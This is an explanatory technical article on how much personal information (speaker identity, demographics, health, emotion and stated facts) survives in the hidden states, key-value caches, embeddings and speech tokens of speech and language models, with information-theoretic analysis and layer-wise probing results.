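# What personal information survives inside speech and language model representations

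## How voices and texts become layers of numbers, and what they say about a person

Speech models and language models are neural networks, which are programs that take in a recording or a text as numbers and pass those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers from the previous one. Developers use these models to transcribe calls, run voice assistants, search documents and hold conversations. The numbers a model computes from an input at any layer are its representation of that input. Representations are computed for a task, such as predicting the next word, but they also retain some personal information. A voice carries the speaker's age and accent along with the words, and a text often reveals more than its writer intended. Companies store representations, sometimes for longer than the original recordings, so the information they retain matters for privacy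 in practice.

### From a sound wave to a single vector

It takes about three seconds to say "My mum drives me to dialysis on Tuesdays". Speech models usually work with 16,000 measurements of air pressure a second, so a model receives the sentence as a list of about 48,000 numbers, called the waveform.

A self-supervised speech model learns from waveforms, without transcripts or labels, by predicting parts of the audio that are hidden during training. One of the most widely used is *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). Its front end consists of seven convolutional blocks. A convolution slides a short window along its input and computes weighted sums at each position. The first block moves its window five samples at a time and the other six move theirs by two, which shortens the sequence by a factor of 5 × 2⁶ = 320. The front end outputs one vector, or frame, every 20 milliseconds,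 or about 50 a second, and each frame covers 25 milliseconds of sound. The example sentence becomes 149 frames. HuBERT and WavLM, two later models that appear throughout this research, have the same front end, according to *Adapting self-supervised models to multi-talker speech recognition using speaker embeddings* (2022).

So far, each frame's vector depends on a stretch of sound too short to hold a whole syllable. In each of the Transformer layers that follow, an operation called self-attention computes, for every frame, a weighted mix of information from all the frames, so the vector at "dialysis" comes to depend on the entire sentence. The vector for one frame at one layer is called a hidden state. The smaller wav2vec 2.0 model has 12 Transformer layers with 768 numbers per frame, and the larger one has 24 layers with 1,024. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes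 in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 models, the deepest of which has 48 layers with 1,280 numbers per frame.

At 768 numbers per frame, 149 frames make 114,432 numbers in every layer, more than twice as many as the waveform had, so lack of room does not force the model to drop information about the speaker. The training task matters more. Baevski and colleagues hide about half of the frames and train the model to pick a compressed version of each hidden frame from a set that also contains 100 wrong ones. All the candidates come from the same recording, so recognizing the speaker is not enough to find the right one. The task therefore does not directly reward the model for keeping or deleting the speaker's identity. WavLM's developers also mixed several voices into the training audio, as *On the Use of Self-Supervised Representation Learning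 for Speaker Diarization and Separation* (2025) explains. This probably makes telling people apart more useful for that model's training task.

Many applications need a single vector, called an embedding, for the whole utterance. The simplest way to get one is to average the frames of one layer, number by number, which turns 149 vectors into one. Averaging blurs the order of the words but better preserves whatever stays constant through the sentence, such as the speaker's pitch range. Other models are trained to tell speakers apart and produce speaker embeddings directly. These embeddings can be very small. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) uses 192 numbers per utterance.

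### From a sentence to tokens, hidden states and a cache

If the same person types the sentence, a tokenizer cuts it into perhaps ten tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through its Transformer layers, producing one hidden state per token per layer. In models that generate text, each token can usually attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The state at "My" therefore contains nothing about dialysis, while the state at "Tuesdays" can reflect everything before it. Anyone who searches hidden states for personal information has to choose a token position as well as a layer.

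For attention, each layer derives two more vectors from each token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to set a weight for each earlier token, then adds up the values using those weights. Earlier keys and values do not change as the text grows, so services save them in a key-value cache and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. OpenAI says its cache holds these arrays and not the tokens themselves, but that gives little protection, if any. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) stresses that the entries correspond one to one with the input tokens, and contrasts them with deep hidden states, which blend meaning from many words. The contrast seems overstated, because hidden states also come one per token, and the keys and values of every layer after the first derive from states that already blend context. Still, the cache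 does hold a trace of the prompt at each position.

For search, an embedding model reduces a text to one vector, often by averaging the final-layer hidden states of all its tokens or by using the state of just one. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. A query about kidney disease can find a sentence about dialysis even if they share no words, because the sentence's vector retains the medical fact.

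### The personal information at stake

*Privacy Implications of Voice and Speech Analysis* (Kröger, Lutz and Raschke, 2020) lists what researchers can infer about speakers from recordings, including their identity, geographical origin, intoxication, sleepiness and socioeconomic status. Most of the personal information in voices and texts falls into five kinds.

| Kind | Examples | A cue that carries it |
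|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is speaking or writing | Resonances set by the length and shape of the vocal tract |
| Demographic attributes | Age, sex, accent, profession | "Mum" instead of "mom", or an "r" that the speaker drops after a vowel |
| Health | Parkinson's disease, depression | The quiet, flat speech common in Parkinson's disease |
| Paralinguistic state | Anger, stress, fatigue | Higher pitch and greater loudness in anger |
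| Facts stated or implied by the words | Illness, family, employer, address | "Dialysis", which implies kidney failure |

The kinds of personal information overlap. *Privacy in Speech Technology* (Bäckström, 2023) classifies such information by how long it lasts and whether the speaker can control it. Bodily characteristics are lasting and hard to control, while emotions are temporary and partly controllable. Anything that lasts can help identify a person. A single angry sentence does not show who is speaking, but a tendency to sound angry narrows the possibilities. Speaking habits also narrow them, and *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (Bäckström, Nguyen and Rech, 2025) finds identifying information even in a speaker's linguistic style. A system that hides "identity" but leaves accent and habitual mood in place therefore hides only some of the identifying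 information.

What a model should discard depends on the service it is used for. Bäckström calls the information a service needs "target information" and everything else "side information". In a medical voice test, the speaker's health is the target, and the words may be private side information. Commercial interest in side information dates back to at least 2019, when *Emotionless* mentioned an Amazon patent on detecting emotions and mental health conditions from users' voices.

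### Where the numbers end up

A model ordinarily discards its hidden states once it has produced its output, but other representations last longer. OpenAI says it may keep encrypted key-value arrays on its machines for up to 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a cache lasts five minutes by default, or one hour at extra cost, and each use restarts that period. Under the company's zero-retention terms, the cache stays in memory and Anthropic does not store the prompts. Embeddings can last longer still in vector databases, which return the ones nearest to a query. OpenAI keeps its customers' vector stores and custom voices until the customers delete them. When a customer only requests embeddings, OpenAI returns the vectors, which the customer can store for years, and keeps no working copy beyond its abuse-monitoring logs. By default it keeps those logs for up to 30 days, and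 they may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs.

Voice profiles are the clearest example of how a representation can remain after its source is gone. If a user opts in, Microsoft Teams can build a profile from what they say in meetings, according to Microsoft's *Overview and configuration of voice and face enrollment*. Microsoft keeps no recording from this automatic enrollment, but it keeps the profile until the user withdraws or the profile goes unused for a year. Amazon's cloud division offered call centers a comparable service until May 2026. That service needed 30 seconds of speech to create a voiceprint, which it stored along with the audio, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*.

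Speech tokens are a newer form of representation. A tokenizer replaces each short stretch of audio with an entry from a finite list, and a language model can then process speech as it does text. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) lists efficient storage and transmission among their advantages. Privacy depends a good deal on the type of token. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) distinguishes phonetic tokens from audio codec tokens. Developers derive phonetic tokens from layers rich in information about speech sounds, and these tokens carry less information about the speaker. Audio codec tokens preserve the voice because they have to allow a faithful reconstruction of the sound.

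The provider is the first party that might read this data, since it has legitimate access and could use the data for another purpose. Bäckström adds companies the provider shares data with and other users of the same service or device. An intruder or an employee with access to the storage might also read it, and *Shadow in the Cache* notes that services deliberately move large caches to outside storage.

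*CachePrune* (2026) describes how one customer of a service can learn another's prompt through a shared cache, without seeing the numbers stored in it. The attacker submits a guess at the text and watches whether the service reuses saved work. If it does, somebody has already sent the same words, and the attacker can piece the prompt together by repeating this with new guesses. OpenAI acknowledges the risk and advises developers to give each of their customers a separate cache key. Its current models also make guessing harder, because the cached opening of a prompt must match in full and be at least 1,024 tokens long. However, an application's fixed instructions, which all its users share, may fill much of that length.

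### Probes, chance level and error rates

Researchers most often test whether a representation contains an attribute by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation while the model stays frozen. For each layer of a speech model, Chiu and colleagues average the frames of a recording and train a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units to predict an attribute such as emotion. They measure accuracy, the share of new recordings that the probe labels correctly. They concede that a small probe may miss information encoded in a complicated form, while a powerful one may succeed through its own learning, so that its success reveals less about the representation.

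An accuracy should also be reported with a chance level, the score that a guesser reaches without the representation. If 29 accents were equally common, chance would be 1 in 29, or 3.4%. But in the celebrity recordings that Rahman and colleagues use, some accents are far more common than others, and a guesser who draws accents at random in proportion to their frequency is right 39% of the time. For three age bands, the same method gives 71%. Even 71% is too low a baseline, because always guessing the most common band would be right about 83% of the time. This follows because the random guesser's accuracy is the sum of the squared shares of the bands, and three shares whose squares add up to 0.71 must include one of about 0.83. One remedy is to average the accuracy equally over the classes (unweighted average recall), so that always guessing the same age band scores only one in three.

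An attacker usually wants to match a voice to a known person, so identity is tested differently, through speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same speaker. The system turns each recording into an embedding, computes a similarity score and accepts a match if the score reaches a threshold. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, uses such a system as the attacker against voice anonymization, which changes a voice to hide the speaker. The attacker compares labeled recordings of known people with the altered recordings that users have released.

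In a made-up example of ten pairs, five come from the same speaker and score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.48. The other five come from different speakers and score 0.66, 0.51, 0.40, 0.33 and 0.19.

| Threshold | Missed matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.60 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.70 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

At a threshold of 0.60, both error rates are 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. If anonymization worked perfectly, the two groups of scores would look alike and the EER would be near 50%. A higher EER means more privacy against this attacker.

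An EER can make an attacker seem more accurate than it is. The challenge's English test set has 997 same-speaker pairs and 40,807 different-speaker pairs. An attacker with an EER of 20% would accept about 798 of the former and 8,161 of the latter, so fewer than one in ten accepted matches would be correct. An EER can also lead readers to underestimate what is disclosed. Bäckström and colleagues argue that a comparison can disclose something even when the true speaker is not the closest match, since a high place in the ranking already rules out many other people.

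### Present, recoverable, revealed

A representation contains personal information if someone with unlimited skill and computing power could extract it. Mutual information measures how much is present, in bits. Failing to find the information with a single probe doesn't prove that it is absent.

A representation may contain information that a given attacker cannot recover. An attribute is recoverable if the attacker predicts it better with the representation than without it, so the attacker's performance has to be compared with the chance level. Recoverability depends on what the attacker has, such as labeled examples to train on or a copy of the model. Researchers call it attribute inference when the attacker predicts a fact that nobody stored, and inversion when the attacker reconstructs the input. An EER or a probe's accuracy measures recoverability for one attacker at a time.

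People who use a system mostly don't see its layers or caches, so it matters to them whether its answers reveal personal information. A chatbot may decline to guess a writer's illness while its hidden states still contain the clues. Training it to decline doesn't necessarily change what a thief could learn from a stored embedding. A correct guess also doesn't by itself show that the system used information about the person, since the same guess might be right for most people.

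Suppose a clinic's search tool stores the sentence about dialysis as an embedding and shows its users only document titles. The vector very likely contains the medical fact. An analyst with a copy of the database and access to the same embedding model could probably recover it, but a thief who has only the vectors and doesn't know which model made them might not be able to. Users who see only the titles may learn nothing about it.

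## Theory: how much a layer can lose

Information can be present in a representation without being recoverable, and information theory has separate measures for how much is present and how much can be recovered. As a recording or text passes through a model, the amount present cannot increase from one layer to the next, but the amount an attacker can recover may increase.

### No layer adds information

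Take a personal attribute A, such as the speaker's identity. Its entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about it, in bits, before anyone has seen any data. An attribute with two equally common values has an entropy of one bit. Picking out one of 1,327 equally likely speakers takes log₂ 1,327, or about 10.4 bits. Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that a representation T removes:

I(A; T) = H(A) − H(A | T)

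Here H(A | T) is the average uncertainty about A that remains for an observer who has seen T and worked out everything that follows from it. The mutual information ranges from zero, when T is independent of A, to H(A), when T determines A completely.

Each layer computes its numbers from those of the previous layer and has no other access to the input. The data processing inequality therefore applies to networks, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, point out. For an input X and successive layers T₁, T₂ and so on:

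I(A; X) ≥ I(A; T₁) ≥ I(A; T₂) ≥ …

Anyone who has the first layer can compute the second, so getting the second as well gives them no new information. Knowledge from training doesn't change this. A model may have learned that dialysis implies kidney failure, but the ideal observer in the definition knows that too, and the model's weights are the same for every user.

The inequality applies only to whole layers. The hidden state at "Tuesdays" can gain information about the dialysis from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from other positions. The average of a late layer's frames may also contain more information about a speaker than the average of an early layer's frames, because averaging destroys different information in each. Researchers can therefore find that identity is easier to predict from the averages of later layers without contradicting the theory.

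### Usable information and an encrypted bit

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this observer with one who must choose from a fixed family V of predictors, for example all linear classifiers. Each predictor f takes in T and outputs a probability for every possible value of A. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can reach:

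H_V(A | T) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[T](A)

Usable information is the improvement over the best prediction the same family can make without T, written here with an empty input ∅:

I_V(T → A) = H_V(A | ∅) − H_V(A | T)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

An encrypted bit shows how far the two measures can differ. Let A be a yes-or-no fact about a speaker, with both answers equally common, and let K be a random key bit. The ciphertext C is 1 when A and K differ and 0 when they match.

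| Attribute A | Key K | Ciphertext C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A layer that holds only C contains zero bits about A, because each value of C occurs equally often with A = 0 and A = 1. Adding K to the layer supplies the full bit, but a linear probe gets none of it, because it can only compute a weighted sum of C and K. On a graph of C against K, the two cases with A = 1 sit at opposite corners of a square and the two with A = 0 sit at the other corners, so no straight line separates them and the probe does best by giving even odds every time.

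Suppose the next layer computes whether C and K differ. Its output is A, which a linear probe can read perfectly. The mutual information has stayed at one bit, but the information usable by a linear probe has risen from zero to one bit. A probe with a hidden layer, such as the one Chiu and colleagues use, could have recovered A one layer earlier.

Xu and colleagues give a realistic example with RSA, a standard encryption scheme. An observer with the public key and unlimited computing power can work out the plain text, so the encrypted text is just as informative in Shannon's sense. A reader with realistic computing power can learn almost nothing from it until it is decrypted. Xu and colleagues describe this gain in usable information as a violation of the data processing inequality, but the inequality still holds for mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a learned feature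 makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

A probe's score measures usable information, and researchers can convert it to bits. Suppose a probe predicts one of two equally common classes, always with 90% confidence, and is right nine times out of ten. Its average log loss is 0.47 bits, so it has extracted 0.53 of the one bit available. The mutual information between the representation and the class is at least that large, and a better probe might extract more. If a linear probe fails, people are protected only against attackers who are limited to linear probes.

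Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for predictor families of limited complexity, the estimation error shrinks as the number of examples grows. Estimators of mutual information do badly on large vectors. For one estimator they discuss, the estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With batches of 256 examples, that limit is 8 bits, which is less than the information needed to identify one speaker among 1,327.

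### The dispute over compression

The inequality allows a layer to lose information but doesn't require it. A long dispute over whether training makes networks discard their input started from the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and others proposed as a definition of a good representation. Given an input X and a target Y, such as the correct label, the best representation T minimizes

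I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

The first term penalizes every bit kept about the input. The second rewards bits that help predict the target, with weight β. A speech recognizer at this optimum would discard everything about the speaker's voice that doesn't help it identify the words.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that ordinary training comes close to this optimum without being designed to. They trained small networks, with at most 12 neurons in a layer, to sort 4,096 possible inputs into two classes. They estimated mutual information by placing each neuron's output in one of 30 bins. Early in training, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer second phase, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed this compression largely explains why deep networks work well on new data.

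Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same result. They then changed the activation function, the nonlinear operation that each neuron applies. The original networks used tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. Training on the whole dataset at every step instead of on random batches made no difference, although the original explanation relied on that randomness. Compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to do well on new data.

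Mutual information is an unhelpful measure of what a layer loses because a trained network normally adds no noise. If the network's inputs and activations are continuous, the mutual information between input and layer is typically infinite, since a real number has infinitely many digits and the layer can preserve them. If there are only 4,096 equally likely inputs, the value is finite but equally unhelpful, because it is 12 bits for every layer that gives each input a different vector, both before and after training. Only rounding or artificial noise changes the value, and neither is part of the network.

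Saxe and colleagues show the effect in a network with a single hidden neuron. As its input weight grows, the binned information first rises. With a tanh activation, it then falls toward one bit, because almost every output is close enough to −1 or 1 to land in one of the two outermost bins. The outputs inside a bin still differ, but binning discards those differences.

Later work narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the estimator to each network and found that ReLU networks compress in some runs, depending on their random starting weights. The average over 50 sets of starting weights showed no distinct phases. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) used networks with arithmetic coarse enough to compute the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. It found compression only in the last hidden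 layer of tanh networks and in no hidden layer of ReLU networks. A review, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), still called the results for supervised networks inconsistent.

The most convincing explanation comes from *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It found that the binned measurements reflected clustering, meaning that representations of inputs from the same class move closer together during training. Clustering helps protect privacy if an attacker sees a noisy or rounded copy of a representation, since nearby vectors are then easy to confuse. In principle, it gives no protection against an attacker with an exact copy.

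### What recent measurements find

*INSIDESSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) measures how evenly the frames of an utterance spread over the available dimensions at each layer of several speech models. On its scale from 0 to 1, most models, including HuBERT and WavLM, start at about 0.82 and decline only to about 0.75 in the final layers. The smaller wav2vec 2.0 model's score instead drops sharply around layer 11 of 12, almost to that of a mel spectrogram, a standard table of sound energy by time and frequency.

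The steady scores suggest that most speech models don't compress their input much. But the scores measure a kind of entropy, not mutual information with the speaker or anything else. If every frame of a recording held nearly the same vector, and that vector differed between speakers, the entropy would be close to zero but the vector would still identify the speaker. The collapse in wav2vec 2.0 therefore doesn't show that information about the speaker is gone.

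For text, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, describe language model training as lossy compression, like making an MP3 file. In the open model OLMo2 7B, information about the input first rose during training and then slowly fell, as the bottleneck theory predicts. The one-billion-parameter version did not show this later compression. Conklin and colleagues measured this by softly assigning each hidden state to a set of random directions and averaging the results over all layers. They then related the states to the current token or to short sequences of up to four tokens.

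Conklin and colleagues measure a quantity that allows comparisons on the same data, but they don't claim that it is the true entropy of the model's states. Their results also describe change during training, so they can't show what each layer of a finished model loses. The researchers did not test for facts about a writer.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured loss at single layers more directly, in image networks. It tested how well a linear decoder could rebuild each layer's input from its output. In seven of nine networks, among layers whose filters span more than one pixel, the share of variance recovered fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. Recovery depended less consistently on depth than on how many dimensions of real variation a layer had to fit into its output. Layers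 with more than enough room for that variation scored near 100% at any depth.

Speech and language Transformers usually keep the same width throughout, and their residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, tend to hinder compression. There is therefore less reason to expect a steep loss of information in them than in image networks. The decoder results also measure usable information, and Spiridonov and colleagues found that larger decoders recovered more from layers with a real bottleneck.

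In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether models retain information that a task doesn't need. They showed a photograph to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. When the question didn't mention people, linear probes on the best hidden layer could still predict whether the photograph contained a person, with a balanced accuracy of 93% to 94%, compared with 50% for guessing.

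They repeated the test on the logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. Accuracy was no better than guessing with only the two logits for "yes" and "no", but returned to 90% to 92% with a few hundred of the highest logits. The presence of a person is a simpler fact than those a voice or a private message can reveal, but the experiment shows that unneeded information can last right up to the output.

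### Compression can spare an attribute

How much a layer compresses its input is little help in judging whether any one personal attribute survives, because an attribute takes up so few bits. At the usual 16 bits per sample, the three-second recording about dialysis occupies 768,000 bits. A layer could discard 99.9% of them and still keep 768. One bit is enough for an attribute with two values, and 10.4 bits are enough to identify one of 1,327 speakers.

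A representation can't contain more information about an attribute than it contains about the whole input, so I(A; T) ≤ I(X; T). Under this limit, compression alone rules out perfect identification among those 1,327 speakers only when the representation keeps fewer than 10.4 bits about the entire recording, which is too few to preserve much of the sentence.

An attribute may also be useful for the model's task. Accent helps a speech recognizer identify vowels, and a writer's nationality helps a language model predict whether "mum" or "mom" comes next. The bottleneck objective favors keeping such information when it improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalty for retaining it.

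A layer can also lose information about one attribute without losing total information about the input. Saxe and colleagues found this in a network with 30 useful inputs and 70 that were pure noise for the task. During training, total information about the input showed no compression, while information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell. A model could similarly lose information about a speaker's accent while its total information rose, so researchers who want to know whether an attribute has survived have to test for that attribute.

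### Why different prompts leave different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a much stronger result for language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output. They show that if training starts from random weights, two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token with probability one. The proof covers decoder-only models, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier ones.

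The proof relies on analytic functions, such as polynomials and exponentials, which equal a convergent power series around every point. Unless an analytic function is zero everywhere, its zeros form a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area.

Pick two different prompts, s and s′, and write r(s; θ) for the last token's final hidden state when the model has weights θ. The squared distance between the two states is

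h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide (produce the same state) exactly when h(θ) = 0. A Transformer combines additions, multiplications, exponentials and other analytic operations, so h is also analytic. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that h isn't zero everywhere.

Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give two different prompts different last states. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, they set the weights so that the last state is just the last token's starting vector plus a vector for its position. If the prompts differ earlier, they make the last position attend almost entirely to the first difference. Collisions therefore occur only on a set of weights with measure zero, and random weights from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, have zero probability of falling in that set. The same holds for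 all pairs at once, because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length.

Training might still steer the weights into a collision. One step of gradient descent changes them to

φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the training loss and η the step size. This map is analytic too. Its Jacobian determinant, which gives the factor by which the step stretches or shrinks volume near a point, is zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, a step can bend or squeeze the cloud of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

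If the last hidden state determines the prompt, the data processing inequality becomes an equality, I(A; T) = I(A; X). The state after "My mum drives me to dialysis on Tuesdays" then contains exactly what the sentence reveals about its writer. The same holds for the full set of hidden states at any layer, since the last state is computed from them. The theorem doesn't cover how hard the information is to extract, but the same researchers provide an algorithm, SIPIT, that rebuilds prompts from hidden states.

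A layer can appear compressed and still keep every prompt distinct, so the lossy compression that Conklin and colleagues report does not contradict the "lossless" result. Soft assignment to a limited set of directions blurs states that lie close together, whereas injectivity requires only that different prompts produce different states, however small the difference. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that states occupied fewer effective dimensions in the last layer than in the first, while the smallest distance between them grew from 1.85 to 4.64. The increase in distance is weaker evidence than it looks, because distances also grow when vectors get longer.

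### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires analytic activation functions, which excludes ReLU because of its sharp corner at zero. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known language models and found analytic activations in all of them. But their list includes Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. This abrupt switching is not analytic, so the proof doesn't directly apply to these models despite their analytic activations. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent, with or without random batches, while developers train most large models with Adam, which uses a different update rule.

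The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. Quantization, which rounds much more coarsely to save memory, can make two different states identical. With ordinary rounding, the experiments found no collisions in any model tested, among about five billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts. Two states counted as a collision if they were within one millionth of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last.

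Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits caused no collisions either, and in three models it increased the smallest final-layer distance by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2. But these tests did not round the stored hidden states, and a service that rounds them could merge states that are distinct under the theorem.

The theorem doesn't cover speech encoders. Its proof assumes sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary and attention only to earlier tokens, whereas models such as HuBERT take in a waveform, pass it through convolutions and let every frame attend to every other. Baevski and colleagues also deliberately rescale each waveform to the same mean and variance before it enters wav2vec 2.0, so two recordings that differ only in volume become the same input, apart from rounding. It is plausible that nothing in these encoders forces them to lose a speaker's identity, but this is unproven. Nikolaou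 and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to music and vision models.

The theorem doesn't directly cover averaged embeddings either. It concerns the last token's state or a layer's full set of states, and averaging can map different sets to the same result, just as 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2. Many embedding models also let tokens attend in both directions. An embedding that is the last token's state in a decoder-only model comes closest to meeting the proof's conditions, as long as the service doesn't shorten or round it.

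### Room for a speaker in 448 bits

Converting speech into tokens always discards information. To make the tokens, developers can sort HuBERT's frames into 500 groups and keep only the number of each frame's group, so many different frames become the same token. This loss doesn't necessarily remove the speaker's identity.

A token chosen from 500 possibilities carries at most log₂ 500, or about 8.97 bits. At 50 tokens a second, the stream can carry up to about 448 bits a second. Identifying one of 1,327 speakers takes about 10.4 bits, which would fit into two tokens, or 40 milliseconds of speech. Identifying one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, which would fit into four tokens.

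The real rate is lower than the ceiling of 448 bits a second, because some tokens are more common than others and neighboring tokens often repeat. English has roughly 40 speech sounds, so at 15 sounds a second the words would take up at most about 80 bits a second. That leaves plenty of capacity under the ceiling that the words don't use.

Tokens could reveal who is speaking even if none of them is dedicated to identity. If a speaker's accent shifts a vowel slightly, the frame may fall into a neighboring group, so the choice of token depends a little on the speaker. If each token added just 0.1 bits of new information about the speaker, about two seconds of speech would supply the 10.4 bits needed to identify them. Whether real tokens do this depends on how the groups divide the sounds, and researchers can find out only by testing them on real voices.

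## Layer-by-layer probing of speech models

In most probing experiments, a speaker's gender is easy to predict from any layer of a speech encoder. The layer where the speaker's identity is easiest to recover varies between experiments, partly because researchers pool frames and split recordings differently.

### Six attributes in 11 models

To probe one layer of a frozen speech model, a researcher averages the layer's frame vectors over each recording, trains a small classifier on most of these averages, and tests it on the rest. Repeating this at every layer, with a new classifier each time, shows how accuracy changes with depth.

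Chiu and colleagues did this for 11 models from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and UniSpeech-SAT families. UniSpeech-SAT is a relative of HuBERT with speaker-aware training. The recordings come from TextrolSpeech, which has more than 330 hours of English from 1,327 speakers. They trained each probe in a single pass through 212,400 recordings, chose the best layer for each attribute on another 23,603 and tested that layer on a separate 200.

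The six probed attributes were speaker identity (1,327 possible values), gender (two in this dataset), emotion (eight), pitch, tempo and energy (roughly, loudness). Software had sorted the recordings into high, normal and low for each of the last three. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the chosen layer in parentheses. Layer 0 is the output of the convolutional front end.

| Model | Speaker | Gender | Pitch | Tempo | Energy | Emotion |
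|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0-Base | 84.5 (3) | 99.5 (3) | 94.0 (1) | 84.0 (8) | 73.5 (3) | 91.0 (7) |
| HuBERT-Base | 75.0 (0) | 98.5 (4) | 93.0 (1) | 83.5 (9) | 68.5 (4) | 89.0 (11) |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Base | 84.0 (0) | 97.5 (4) | 94.5 (0) | 83.0 (10) | 67.5 (1) | 88.5 (8) |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Base-Plus | 76.0 (0) | 100.0 (3) | 94.0 (0) | 87.0 (11) | 67.0 (3) | 89.0 (7) |
| WavLM-Base | 80.5 (0) | 99.5 (4) | 92.5 (1) | 84.5 (10) | 67.5 (0) | 88.5 (7) |
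| WavLM-Base-Plus | 83.5 (0) | 98.5 (3) | 94.0 (0) | 87.5 (10) | 75.0 (1) | 90.5 (7) |
| wav2vec 2.0-Large | 96.5 (19) | 99.5 (19) | 93.0 (1) | 86.5 (15) | 70.0 (19) | 93.5 (15) |
| HuBERT-Large | 95.0 (3) | 99.0 (6) | 90.0 (3) | 86.0 (24) | 72.0 (5) | 92.0 (13) |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Large | 96.5 (4) | 98.5 (4) | 93.0 (2) | 88.5 (24) | 71.0 (3) | 93.5 (9) |
| WavLM-Large | 99.5 (3) | 99.5 (4) | 92.5 (3) | 86.0 (20) | 72.0 (3) | 94.0 (10) |
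| HuBERT-XLarge | 95.0 (6) | 99.5 (7) | 93.5 (3) | 89.5 (48) | 73.5 (12) | 93.5 (15) |

Using WavLM-Large's third layer, the probe picked the right speaker out of 1,327 for 199 of the 200 recordings, while random guessing would be right less than once in a thousand tries. In five of the six smaller models, the probe identified speakers best from layer 0, where each frame covers only 25 milliseconds of sound. Averaging those frames summarizes how the voice sounds, which is enough to pick the right person at least three times in four.

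Pitch is also easiest to predict from the first few layers. Tempo is easiest to predict from much later layers, and in three of the larger models, from the last layer. Gender is easy to predict from every layer.

Small differences in the table mean little, because each test recording counts for half a percentage point and a score near 84% has a margin of error of about five points. The accuracies on the 23,603 validation recordings are more precise, and for identity they are within three points of those in the table.

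The probes' emotion scores of 88.5% to 94% are less impressive than they look. Emotional datasets make up 16% of the collection, and every other recording is labeled "neutral". If the test recordings have a similar mix, a classifier that always answered "neutral" would be right at least 84% of the time. The emotional speech also comes from separate datasets with their own recording conditions, so a probe could gain some accuracy by recognizing the dataset instead of the emotion.

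Chiu and colleagues also probed five models trained specifically to tell speakers apart. The probe identified 98% to 99% of the test speakers from these models' embeddings, about the same as from WavLM-Large's third layer. Tempo was much harder to predict from them, at 67.5% to 71.5%, and pitch and energy were somewhat harder. The gap was smaller for emotion, and one speaker model, CAM++, scored 93%, above all six smaller self-supervised models. A company that stores hidden states from a general speech model may therefore be unintentionally storing the equivalent of voiceprints.

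### Speaker identity in the last layers

In the smaller speech models that Sadok and Alameda-Pineda tested, linear probes predicted pitch and speaker identity best from early layers and less well from later ones. This gives some support to an older view that lower layers capture sound and upper layers capture only language. If that view were correct, a service could protect speakers by storing only the last layer's output.

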